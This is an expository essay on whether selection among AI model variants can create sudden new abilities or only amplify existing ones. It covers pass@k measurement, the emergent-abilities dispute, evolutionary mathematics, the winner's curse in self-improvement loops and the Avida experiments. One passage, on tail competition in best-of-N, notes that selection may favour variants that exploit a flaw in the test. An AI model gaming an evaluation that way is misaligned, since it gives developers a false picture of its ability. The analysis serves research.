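# Can Selection Among AI Variants Produce Sudden New Capabilities, or Does It Only Amplify Existing Ones?

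## What selection among AI variants is, and what counts as a jump

Selection among AI variants means making several versions of an AI system, testing them, and keeping, copying or combining the versions that score best. Some researchers think selection only amplifies what the starting model could already do, making it more frequent or more reliable. Others think repeated rounds of selection can occasionally produce a large gain in ability that nobody could have drawn out of the starting model. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how developers make and copy AI systems and how they measure what a system can do.

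A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network repeatedly predicts the next token of a text (a word or piece of a word), and an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Fine-tuning continues training on a narrower task. It may use reinforcement learning, in which a person or an automatic check rates the model's outputs and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Developers themselves choose the training settings, called hyperparameters, such as the size of each adjustment.

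### Variation, scoring and inheritance

Selection is a loop with training inside it. It starts from a parent model, makes variants, gives each one a score (its fitness), and builds the next generation from those that scored well. The loop makes progress only if the variation is heritable, meaning that a copy of a good variant keeps whatever made it good. Because a language model's outputs are partly random, a variant can also score well by luck, which its copies don't inherit.

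In *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026) set the chance that a given model supplies the next copy proportional to e raised to its fitness, so a model that scores one unit higher is about 2.7 times as likely to supply it. In their account, fitness need not be the quantity that training reduces or change smoothly with the weights, so it can be the result of a pass/fail test.

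What a descendant inherits depends on how the developers make the variants. The simplest way is to add random noise to the weights. Evolution strategies (ES) work like this, and Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, set out one step. Take the parent's weights θ, make N variants by adding a different random perturbation ε to each, score them all, and rescale the scores to r. The new parent is

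θ′ = θ + (α/N) · Σ rₙεₙ

where α sets the step size. No single variant survives this. The next parent inherits a score-weighted average of all the perturbations, so one brilliant variant in a population of 30 (a size that has worked for language models) contributes one term in 30, though a heavily weighted one. A scheme that kept the best variant outright would carry it forward whole.

Variants can also be separate training runs. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) trained several networks side by side with different settings and compared them at intervals. When a network fell behind, they replaced its weights and settings with those of a better one, which they called "exploit". They then altered the copied settings ("explore") and continued training. The descendant inherits everything the better network had learned. The random alteration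 affects only the settings, and further changes to the weights come from ordinary training. If a developer instead completes many training runs and picks the best, there is selection but no inheritance, because nothing descends from the winner.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models. *Model Merging to Evolution* (2026) describes a version that starts with several specialist models descended from one pre-trained model. The method takes each specialist's offset, which is its weights minus the pre-trained weights, and adds a weighted sum of these offsets to the pre-trained model. In *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025) merge models repeatedly. Each round picks two models from an archive, mixes their weights in one proportion before a random split point and in the reverse proportion after it, and adds the resulting child model to the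 archive if it beats the worst model there. When they began from trained models, they switched off random mutation, so each child's weights came only from mixing its parents' weights.

In the remaining kind of variant, the model's weights stay fixed and the program around it changes. The program may include the instructions the model receives, the tools it can call, or the code that checks and retries its answers. A program that lets a model act over many steps is usually called an agent. In code evolution, a language model also writes the variants, and the better-scoring programs go into its prompt for the next round. Each generation passes on text while the model stays the same, but the program can accumulate a great deal that the model would not have produced in one attempt.

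### Counting what a model can do

A test of whether selection added anything has to establish what the base model could do beforehand, and a single attempt per problem is a poor way to find out. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, and attempts are independent, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and so

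pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

averaged over the problems in the test. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give three programming problems on which Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. Putting those numbers into the formula gives:

| Chance per attempt | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
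|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.17 | 17% | 84% | nearly 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| Average of the three | 36% | 63% | 80% |

The model stays the same from left to right. On the full set of 164 problems used by Chen and colleagues, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample and 70.2% with 100. In practice p is unknown, and they showed that substituting an observed success rate into the formula gives a biased answer. Instead, they drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include no correct one.

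At large k, pass@k measures coverage, the range of problems a model can solve at all. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tests what training did by subtracting the base model's pass@256 from the trained model's. If pass@1 rose but this difference is negative, the model has become more reliable on a narrower range of problems.

Pass@k can mislead in both directions. If a model produces an answer once in a thousand attempts, the chance of seeing it in 128 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹²⁸, or about 12%. A researcher who sees no successes in 128 attempts has therefore learned little about that one problem, because the result only makes a success rate above about 2.3% unlikely. A 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once would require about 3,000 attempts. Failure across a whole family of similar problems is much better evidence. With 128 attempts on each of 100 problems, an ability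 with a one-in-a-thousand success rate should produce about 13 successes.

The opposite problem is guessing. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Pass@k* that pass@k tends to 1 as k grows for any p above zero. On one set of probability questions, the correct answers took only 30 different values, and the base model reached a pass@k of 1 after 8,192 attempts. They propose Cover@τ instead, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of attempts succeed. On a harder version of the same questions, the base model beat its trained descendants on pass@k at very large k, but it lost that lead on Cover@τ once τ rose to just 2.5%. Guessing also affects measures of what a population can do. Abrantes and colleagues tracked the share of handwritten digits that at least one model in an archive of 20 labelled correctly, and noted that 20 random models would cover 87.8%, since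 there are only ten possible labels.

### Sudden and new are separate questions

People who say that an ability "emerged" often mean both that the gain was sudden and that the ability was new. A gain is sudden if it is much larger than the steps before it. An ability is new if nobody could get the base model to show it with any prompt, steering or feasible number of attempts they tried. Either can occur without the other, because suddenness depends on how performance changed along the way, while novelty depends only on how the final model compares with the base model.

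Most improvement is probably a moderate gain in something the model could already do, rather than a jump. Dragoi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter model on simple equations and polynomial multiplication, then tested it on integration. The base model's integration answers were already right about 50% of the time, and a standard training method raised that to about 60%.

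A model can also suddenly show an ability it already had. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. By intervening on the model's internal representations, they could get small blue circles well before ordinary requests produced them. Anyone testing only with ordinary requests would have dated the ability too late, and might have concluded that the model had just acquired it. Park and colleagues also mention language models that did badly on several tasks in a large benchmark but improved greatly when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, with no change to their weights. An ability that a model has but doesn't show in response to ordinary requests is called latent, and it is the first explanation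 to rule out when a variant suddenly does well.

New abilities can grow gradually. Chen and colleagues started from general-purpose GPT models that solved close to 0% of their programming problems, even with 100 attempts at each. After fine-tuning on 159 gigabytes of Python code, a 300-million-parameter model solved 13.2% on a single attempt and a 12-billion-parameter model solved 28.8%, and the pass rates rose smoothly with model size. The example is imperfect because the smooth rise is across models of different sizes, not within one model during training. GPT-3 could also already write very simple programs, so the new ability was programming at the level of this test.

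The two views of selection disagree about the remaining combination, a capability that is both sudden and new. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built puzzles in a programming syntax they had invented, so it could not have appeared in any model's pre-training data. On one family of these puzzles, their four-billion-parameter base model solved none of the problems in 128 attempts each. Reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward stalled because no attempt ever earned a reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case passed, as a warm-up, before switching back to pass/fail. The success rate stayed under 1% for about 450 steps, then jumped to nearly 100%. This shows that a capability can be both sudden and new, but it is not yet evidence about selection between variants, because reinforcement learning adjusts one model and does not choose among several.

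### Where to look for a jump, and how to size it

The same history of a population of variants can look abrupt or smooth depending on which score is plotted. Suppose 50 variants all score zero, and each has a 2% chance in the next generation of acquiring an ability that raises its score to 90. The average should rise only to 1.8, and the typical variant should still score zero. But the best score has a 64% chance of jumping to 90, by the same calculation as pass@k with variants in place of attempts. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a similar pattern across model sizes when they trained small models that differed only in their random seeds. The most common score jumped, while the average changed more smoothly.

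The right measure depends on the purpose. A developer who will release one model cares about the best variant. In evolution strategies (ES), the next parent inherits an average of perturbations, so a jump in one variant may have little effect on it.

The best variant's score also needs the most care, because picking the highest score favors lucky variants. If 50 identical variants take a 100-question test, each with an even chance of getting any question right, the top one will typically score about 61. On new questions, it would typically score about 50. A claimed jump in the best variant therefore means little until someone rescores it on problems that weren't used to select it.

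A natural way to judge the size of a jump is to compare it with earlier progress. One formula, from work on a benchmark called BIG-Bench, divides the range of scores by the typical step between them, taken as the square root of the median squared step. The result is negative if performance fell. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The steps are 5, 10 and 70, so the typical step is 10, the range is 85, and the result is 8.5. Four evenly spaced scores would give 3, so the formula does detect the jump.

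The measure is crude, though. Eleven evenly spaced scores give 10, more than the leap does, because there are more of them, so the measure is only useful for comparing series of equal length. A long flat stretch also pushes the typical step towards zero and the result towards infinity. For selection runs, it seems safer to report the step itself, the steps before it, and how much the score varies across repeats of the test.

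### The dispute over emergent abilities

Much of this vocabulary comes from an argument about model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. The paper collected dozens of cases. GPT-3's score on a test of short arithmetic problems stayed near zero across several sizes and rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. The score of another model, LaMDA, rose sharply at 68 billion. On a test of word meanings, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and Google's PaLM did better than chance only at 540 billion.

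A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, argued that the way answers are scored can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, its expected score is pᴸ. For a ten-token answer, as p rises from 60% to 100% in steps of ten points, the score goes from 0.6% to 2.8%, 11%, 35% and 100%. Accuracy per token rises steadily, but most of the increase in the score comes in the last two steps.

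"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. Rescoring the same GPT-3 arithmetic answers by the number of wrong tokens turned the sharp rise into a smooth one. Generating more test questions showed that the small models' accuracy had been above chance all along, but too low for the original test to detect. In BIG-Bench, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade. The paper also produced apparent emergence in image models by choosing a harsh enough score. It concluded that some claimed cases were artefacts, but that large models might still have genuine emergent abilities.

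Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They reported that the models' prediction error was already falling at sizes where task scores stayed flat. They also argued that harsh scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, since scores rose sharply even on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer. Later replies looked for abrupt changes that remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked two broad knowledge tests through training using accuracy, the probability given to the right answer, and the Brier score (a squared prediction error). All three measures had a turning point at the same level of pre-training loss. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures of a small model's output shifted together, and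 Zhao and colleagues found that their models still fell into two separate clusters under a continuous error measure. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still presented the suddenness as contested.

The metric argument seems right that a jump in an all-or-nothing score is weak evidence of a jump in the underlying ability, but it doesn't settle whether the ability is new. Sun and colleagues' full-pass score was also all-or-nothing, so the scoring may explain some of the abruptness in their curve. The base model still failed completely on those puzzles, regardless of the curve's shape. A visible jump can also matter when the underlying ability improves smoothly, because a program that passes nine tests in ten still does not work.

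In a selection loop, the score determines which variants leave descendants, whereas in the argument about model size it only measured results, and changing it did not change the models. If fitness is pass/fail, a variant that gets nine parts of a problem right but misses another scores zero, the same as one that gets none right, so the loop cannot favour the better one. A similar problem stalled Sun and colleagues until they gave partial credit. The choice of score therefore affects which abilities selection can reach, as well as how sudden their arrival looks.

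## The case that selection only amplifies what is already there

Selection copies some variants and discards others, and neither step creates anything that was not already in the population. The case for amplification combines this observation with arithmetic about how much anyone can gain by choosing well from a fixed supply. Biologists and statisticians worked out most of that arithmetic long before AI models existed.

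### What copying does to a population

Suppose a population contains several types of variant, and each variant of type i produces copies at a rate fᵢ, its fitness. If there are yᵢ variants of that type, their number grows at the rate fᵢyᵢ. Developers can only run so many models, so the useful quantity is the type's share xᵢ, which is yᵢ divided by the total. The total grows in proportion to the average fitness f̄. A share's percentage growth is the growth of the type minus the growth of the total, and so

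dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

This is the replicator equation. A type's share grows in proportion to both its current share and its fitness advantage over the average. Because xᵢ multiplies the whole right-hand side, a type with zero share stays at zero, however fit it would have been. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) shows that this remains true when fitness depends on the rest of the population, as it would if variants were scored by playing against each other.

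The equation does allow sudden changes in the average. Suppose one variant in 10,000 has an ability that lets it leave twice as many copies per generation as the others. After ten generations its descendants make up about 9% of the population, and after seventeen they make up about 93%. A plot of the average score would show a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise, although one variant had the ability from the start.

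Population-based training (PBT) fits this description closely. Borghi and colleagues write its dynamics as the sum of two terms, one for ordinary training and one for selection and mutation. Selection only changes how common each existing combination of weights and settings is, so it cannot introduce a combination that is absent from the population. Mutation changes only the settings, so new weights can come only from training. If a PBT run produces a new ability, then gradient-based training created it. Selection may still have contributed by determining which networks continued training and with what settings.

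### Selection uses up variation, and mutation supplies it

In separate generations, a type's next share is xᵢfᵢ/f̄. The new average fitness is then the average of f² divided by f̄, and subtracting the old average leaves

change in average fitness = Var(f)/f̄

where Var(f) is the variance of fitness across the population. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives this as a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. Variance is never negative, so without mutation the average can't fall. It can't rise forever either. Take three types with fitness 10, 20 and 30 in equal shares. The average goes from 20 to 23.3, then to 25.7, and creeps towards 30 as the weaker types disappear and the variance runs out. It never passes 30, the fitness of the best type present at the beginning.

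The theorem assumes that each type's fitness is constant. When variants compete in a game like rock-paper-scissors, their shares can cycle without settling, and the population may not improve at all. Even then, selection alone cannot produce a type that is missing from the population.

A more general result, the Price equation, covers any measurable trait z and allows offspring to differ from their parents:

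change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average change in z from parent to offspring

The covariance (Cov) is positive when variants with more of the trait also tend to be fitter, and the last average weights each parent by its number of offspring. Queller (2017), in *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution*, argues that this equation is the most fundamental theorem of evolution. It is useful here because it separates two effects that people often conflate. The covariance term changes how common existing traits are, while anything that no parent had must enter through the second term.

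Adding mutation to the replicator equation makes the same point for a single type. If Qᵢⱼ is the probability that a copy of type j comes out as type i, then

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Qᵢⱼ fⱼ xⱼ − f̄xᵢ

When xᵢ is zero, the last term vanishes. The sum is then positive only if some type already in the population reproduces and can produce type i by mutation. Hofbauer and Sigmund also describe a simpler version with a small constant inflow ε of every type, where a missing type gains share at the rate ε. In both versions, mutation or inflow introduces the missing type, and selection only affects what happens to it afterwards.

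The argument depends on what counts as a type. If a type is an exact set of weights, every random perturbation creates a new one, and the claim that selection adds nothing is true but uninteresting. The argument has force when types are abilities, but then a defender of amplification must also claim that mutating a trained model rarely produces abilities it lacked.

One reason to expect this is that most random changes do damage. Harris calculates the effect in a simple case, where fitness follows a bell curve around a single peak and mutation adds random noise in d dimensions. If the noise is a tenth as wide as the peak, his formula gives a long-run average fitness of about 95% of the peak for one dimension, but under 1% for 100 dimensions. When mutation lowers fitness on a narrow peak faster than selection can restore it, a population can end up on a lower, broader peak instead, which biologists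 call survival of the flattest. Only directions that affect the score count towards d, so d may be far smaller than the billions of weights in a large network, and random perturbation may do less damage than the number of weights suggests. The result also concerns populations that keep mutating, whereas a developer can save the best variant and leave it unchanged.

### Picking the best of N

In a single round of selection, a developer makes N variants, tests them, and keeps the best. The chance that all N fall below some level of ability is the chance that one does, raised to the power N, so the best variant usually lies near the level that about one variant in N exceeds. If ability among the variants follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the upper tail thins out so quickly that making ten times as many variants usually raises the best one's ability only slightly.

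No simple exact formula gives the average score of the best of N variants, but *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a good approximation for N up to 100 million: (0.2069 · ln ln N + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations above the mean. The last column below applies it to variants that average 50 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 2 points.

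| Variants (N) | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 53.1 |
| 100 | 2.50 | 55.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 56.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 57.7 |

Increasing the number of variants a hundredfold, from 100 to 10,000, adds less than three points. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives √(2 ln N) standard deviations as an upper bound on the expected maximum of N draws, so returns diminish as N grows. It calculates that ten billion draws would reach only about 6.4 standard deviations. A wider spread helps more than a bigger population. Doubling the standard deviation would double the gain at any N, while squaring N from 100 to 10,000 raises it by only about half.

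The assumption of a bell curve has some support from a related case. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) collected the scores that a reward model, a network trained to rate answers, gave to 5,000 sampled continuations of a partial answer to a competition mathematics problem. The bulk of the distribution was often skewed, but its upper tail closely matched a normal distribution's. But these scores were for answers from one small model, and the abilities of different variants could be distributed quite differently.

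The expected best of N variants grows much faster if the distribution of scores has a heavy tail. In *Extreme bandits*, Carpentier and Valko (2014) analyse distributions in which the chance of exceeding x falls off as x^−α. For α above 1, the expected best grows roughly as N^(1/α). With α = 2, a hundredfold increase in N multiplies it by ten, compared with about 1.5 for the bell curve. They also point out that a heavy-tailed source often has a low average. A developer who compares ways of making variants by their average score could therefore discard the one most likely to produce an outstanding variant.

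Heavy tails can't appear in scores with an upper limit. Accuracy, for example, stops at 100% however many variants are tested. A power law could appear in an open-ended score, such as how many times faster a program runs.

The result also fails for two-humped distributions, which seem more relevant to sudden abilities. Suppose one variant in 1,000 belongs to a second hump, ten standard deviations above the first. A developer who makes 100 variants has about a 10% chance of getting at least one from the second hump. With 1,000 variants the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. When one appears, the best score jumps from around three standard deviations to around ten in a single round. Zhao and colleagues found two clusters among models trained from different random seeds, which suggests that such distributions occur.

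A defender of amplification can reply that selection only found the unusual variant, and that its ability came from whatever process made the variants. That seems correct, but it concedes that making many variants and keeping the best can produce a jump. Whether it does depends on the shape of the distribution, which the replicator equation doesn't determine. The defender can also reply that the upper hump may consist of variants in which a latent ability of the base model has become visible.

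### How far best-of-N can move a model's outputs

The same reasoning applies to selecting among answers from one model. In best-of-N sampling, a developer draws N answers to a prompt, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. An answer can be returned only if at least one of the N draws produced it. If the model gives that answer with probability p on each draw, the chance that any draw produces it is at most Np. So best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely, however good the scoring is.

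Researchers usually express the overall shift as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This takes the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become and averages it over the answers that the new procedure gives. Since no answer becomes more than N times as likely, the divergence can't exceed log N. A slightly tighter figure comes from ranking all possible answers by score on a scale u from 0 to 1. An ordinary draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, but the best of N lands at u with density N·uᴺ⁻¹. The average of log u under that density is −1/N, so the average of log(N·uᴺ⁻¹) is

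log N − (N − 1)/N

With natural logarithms, the formula gives about 3.6 for N = 100 and 8.2 for N = 10,000. Many papers used it as if it were exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound, because the derivation ignores the chance of drawing the same answer more than once. If a model has just two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula's value keeps growing with N.

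The bound is severe for answers that the model almost never gives. An answer with a one-in-a-billion chance still has at most a one-in-100,000 chance after best-of-10,000. One example in Beirami and colleagues' paper is a model with five possible outputs. The best has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. As N grows, the divergence levels off early, because selection already nearly always picks the best of the four common outputs. It starts rising again only as N approaches 10,000 and the rare output begins to appear. Someone who stopped at N = 1,000 would probably conclude that more sampling was pointless.

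That example also shows that amplification can look like a jump. The selected answer changes abruptly once N is large enough for the samples to include the rare output, even though the underlying model hasn't changed.

The strict rule about zero shares does not apply here, because a language model normally gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability above zero. In that sense every output is "already there", including a correct proof of an open theorem. The strict version of the amplification view therefore rules out nothing when applied to outputs, and the argument has to rest on the factor of N instead. An answer whose probability is far below one in the number of samples anyone can practically draw is out of reach for one round of selection, and it counts as new under the definition used here.

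Comparisons between models can make amplification look more impressive than it is. Beirami and colleagues prove that the best of N answers beats a single answer from the same model at most N/(N + 1) of the time, counting ties as half. The best of 100 answers can therefore win up to 99% of the time. So a variant that beats its parent in 99 of 100 comparisons may only be giving answers that the parent would give once in a hundred attempts.

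### How much of a winner's lead is luck

So far we have assumed that the developer knows each variant's ability exactly. Real test scores reflect noise as well as ability, and noise has usually raised the top score.

Animal breeders have a formula for the consequences. Let S, the selection differential, be how far the selected parents' average lies above the average of the population. Let R, the response, be how far their offspring lie above the same average. Then

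R = h²S

where h², the heritability, is the part of the variance that parents pass on. For an AI model that developers can copy exactly, the main thing that fails to pass on is luck in the test. Write a score as true ability plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The best guess of a variant's ability, given its score, keeps only a fraction of its lead, and that fraction is the variance of ability divided by the variance of scores. This fraction plays the part of h².

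If half the variance in scores is noise, h² is 0.5. The best of 100 variants will typically score 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, but on a fresh test it should score only about 1.25 above. Statisticians call this drop the winner's curse. In the earlier example of 50 identical variants, h² is zero, so the top scorer fell all the way back to average on new questions.

Longer tests reduce the problem. Suppose 100 variants average 50% accuracy and their true abilities have a standard deviation of 5 points. On a 100-question test, the noise also has a standard deviation of 5 points, so h² is 0.5. The winner appears to lead the average by nearly 18 points but actually leads by about 9. With 400 questions, the noise halves and h² rises to 0.8. The winner's apparent lead shrinks to 14 points, but its real lead grows to about 11 because selection more reliably picks the better variants.

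Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this in small language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each generation, the loop gave the model its current instruction and four of its failures, and the model wrote four new versions. The loop scored them on a small set of questions and adopted the best if it beat the current instruction. In one set of runs, they also scored every version on 600 questions that the loop never used.

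On a question-classification task, between 75% and 100% of first-generation rewrites of a one-sentence instruction were real improvements. In later generations, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the instruction they would replace, depending on the setting. When Hu and Tang simulated selection with 16 questions, the winner's real lead over the other rewrites was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead. This pattern fits the amplification view fairly well, since a better instruction can quickly bring out what a fixed model can do, after which little may be left to bring out. It is weak evidence about more capable systems, because most of the models were small and four rewrites per generation provide little variation.

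The error accumulated over whole runs. In a preregistered study by Hu and Tang, the final score on the selection questions exceeded accuracy on unused questions by 13 to 20 points when the loop used 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. Stricter rules for accepting changes did not reliably produce better final instructions. Two established prompt optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2, also had inflated validation scores, by as much as 26 and 7 points respectively with 16 questions. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) also reports a consistent upward bias in the scores of tuned winners from 11 open-weight models, compared with reference values from repeated simulation.

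A loop can even appear to make steady progress while it gets worse. A change that really lowers the score by one standard deviation of the noise will still beat the current version about 16% of the time, and when it does, it will appear to raise the score by about half a standard deviation on average. Hu and Tang show that if all the proposed changes are equally harmful and the loop draws new test questions each generation, true performance drifts down while every accepted change looks like a gain. Reusing the same questions may work differently, because a version accepted by luck keeps its lucky score, which can make it hard for even better versions to replace it. Hu and Tang's data are consistent with this explanation, but they did not isolate it as the cause.

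Public leaderboards have the same problem on a larger scale. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examined 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. Two entries shared the lead at 79.2%, a score the paper estimated was inflated by 0.9 points through luck. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, 7 of them by less than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To check their method, the researchers chose winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Their correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

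These figures also limit what luck can explain. On a 500-question test, the noise in one score has a standard deviation of at most about 2.2 points. The luckiest of 100 equally able variants would typically gain less than 6 points from this noise, and the luckiest of 10,000 less than 9. A 30-point leap on such a test is almost certainly not luck, though on a 16-question test it could be. The winner's curse can therefore explain many small records and leaps on small tests, but little of a large gain on a large test.

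Retesting on new questions exposes noise that changes from one test to the next, but it does not expose a mistake that the scorer makes every time. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study a reward model that gives correct answers a higher average score than incorrect ones. If the scores of incorrect answers are more spread out, the very highest scores eventually belong to incorrect answers. Under bell curves with means μ and standard deviations σ, the crossover comes at roughly

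N* = exp[(μ_correct − μ_incorrect)² / 2(σ_incorrect − σ_correct)²]

Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average than incorrect ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for incorrect ones. Drawing more answers then tends to improve the selected answer up to about 260 samples, but makes it worse well beyond that. The formula should also apply to variants if some earn their scores through ability and others by exploiting a flaw in the test. In that case, selection amplifies the existing tendency to exploit the flaw rather than the ability the developer wanted.

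### Fixed variation and fresh variation

The argument is strongest for one round of selection on a fixed set of variants, because choosing among them can't produce an ability that none of them has. If their abilities follow a bell curve, making many more variants improves the best one only slightly. Best-of-N sampling can make an answer at most N times as likely. Repeated copying without mutation is also limited, since average fitness stops rising at the fitness of the best original type.

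These results do not carry over to repeated rounds of selection in which each generation consists of variants of the previous winners. The mean and spread in the best-of-N calculation are then those of the current parent model, and both can change from round to round. A score four standard deviations above the base model's mean may be out of reach from that model but close to the mean of its tenth-generation descendant. The replicator equation without mutation can't be used to determine whether small gains accumulate in this way, through cumulative selection.

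Harris's main model, in which AI systems design their own successors, shows how much depends on the source of variation. It represents the systems' possible descendants as an endlessly branching tree. Fitness need not increase, because a line of systems might design worse and worse successors. But suppose fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed minimum chance of starting a line of exact copies of itself. Harris proves that the population's fitness then converges to the highest value that any chain of designs from the starting system can reach, even if the starting system's own fitness is far lower.

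This means selection is limited by which designs can be reached, not by which are already present, but the amplification view could still hold in practice. Convergence describes only the long run, and a design that is reachable in principle may be too improbable for anyone to find. The model that generates the changes may also keep producing the same kinds, in which case new variation would add little after the first few rounds.

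## The case that repeated selection can build new abilities

The winners of one generation are the parents of the next. Once a useful change has spread through a population, every new variant starts with it, so an improvement that once needed two lucky changes in the same variant now needs only one. Evolutionary biologists call this cumulative selection. People who expect it to produce new abilities can still accept the replicator equation. They argue that selection determines which variants become parents, and therefore which changes the population can produce next.

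### The arithmetic of small steps

Suppose an ability needs five changes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in any new variant. The chance that all five appear in one variant is 1 in 10¹⁵. A developer who makes 1,000 variants per generation, always starting from the base model, would wait about a trillion generations for one.

Now suppose that each change raises the score and the developer builds each generation from the best variant of the previous one. The chance that at least one of 1,000 variants has the next change is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Each step therefore takes 1.6 generations on average, and all five take about eight generations and fewer than 8,000 variants. This assumes the changes must come in a fixed order. If any order works, the first step can happen in five ways, and the total falls to about six generations.

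In an intermediate case, a partly finished ability neither raises nor lowers the score. If the developer keeps 1,000 separate lines going and no line ever loses a change, some line should have all five changes after about 270 generations.

| Effect of a partly finished ability | Typical wait with 1,000 variants per generation |
|---|---|
| Each change raises the score | 8 generations |
| Changes are harmless, and lines keep them | 270 generations |
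| Partial versions don't survive | about a trillion generations |

In the first case, someone who tests only for the finished ability will see several generations fail before one succeeds. The success looks sudden, although the population was improving all along. The ability is also new in practice, because nobody could have found it by sampling variants of the base model. But if the developer's loop also rewards only the finished ability, selection can't favor the intermediate steps, and the wait becomes one of the two longer ones.

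### An experiment that took the steps away

The example assumes that a complex ability breaks down into useful parts. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested how much this assumption matters using Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves, sometimes with errors. Programs that obtain more computing time reproduce faster. Each population began with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions. Fifteen of those instructions handled copying, and the rest did nothing.

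A program earned extra computing time by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The two easiest functions each doubled the rate at which the program received computing time, and the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU outputs a 1 wherever two input strings match and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logic instruction available was "not and", and EQU needs at least five of these, coordinated with other instructions that move data. No single mutation of the original program could produce even the easiest function.

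| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| Only EQU | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row had more chances to find EQU by luck, because their programs stayed shorter and reproduced faster. They tested an average of 21.5 million different programs each, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned a reward. The middle row shows that no particular simpler function was essential. Populations could reach EQU by many routes, provided that enough of the steps along the way earned a reward.

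EQU appeared abruptly. In 19 of the 23 successful populations, the first program to perform it differed from its parent by a single mutation, and in the other four by two. But in the population the researchers studied most closely, removing any one of 35 of the program's 60 instructions destroyed EQU. The original program had lacked 27 of those 35 instructions, and 26 of those 27 had arrived before any ancestor performed EQU. Many of them had been serving simpler functions.

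Evolving EQU also involved harmful mutations. The winning line in that population went through 111 genetic changes, the last of which produced EQU. Of these, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The change just before EQU disabled one of the easiest functions and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever carried it, but one of them produced the first EQU performer. When the researchers reversed this mutation in that descendant, EQU disappeared. They found that EQU depended on a harmful mutation in two other populations as well. A developer who kept only the highest scorer in each generation would have discarded all three lines.

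The researchers anticipated the complaint that they had biased the experiment toward success by choosing an ability with useful parts and rewarding those parts. They answered that evolutionary theory requires such parts. This seems a good answer for biology, but the question is harder for AI, because a developer usually wants an ability that no existing model has and may not know what its parts are or how to score them.

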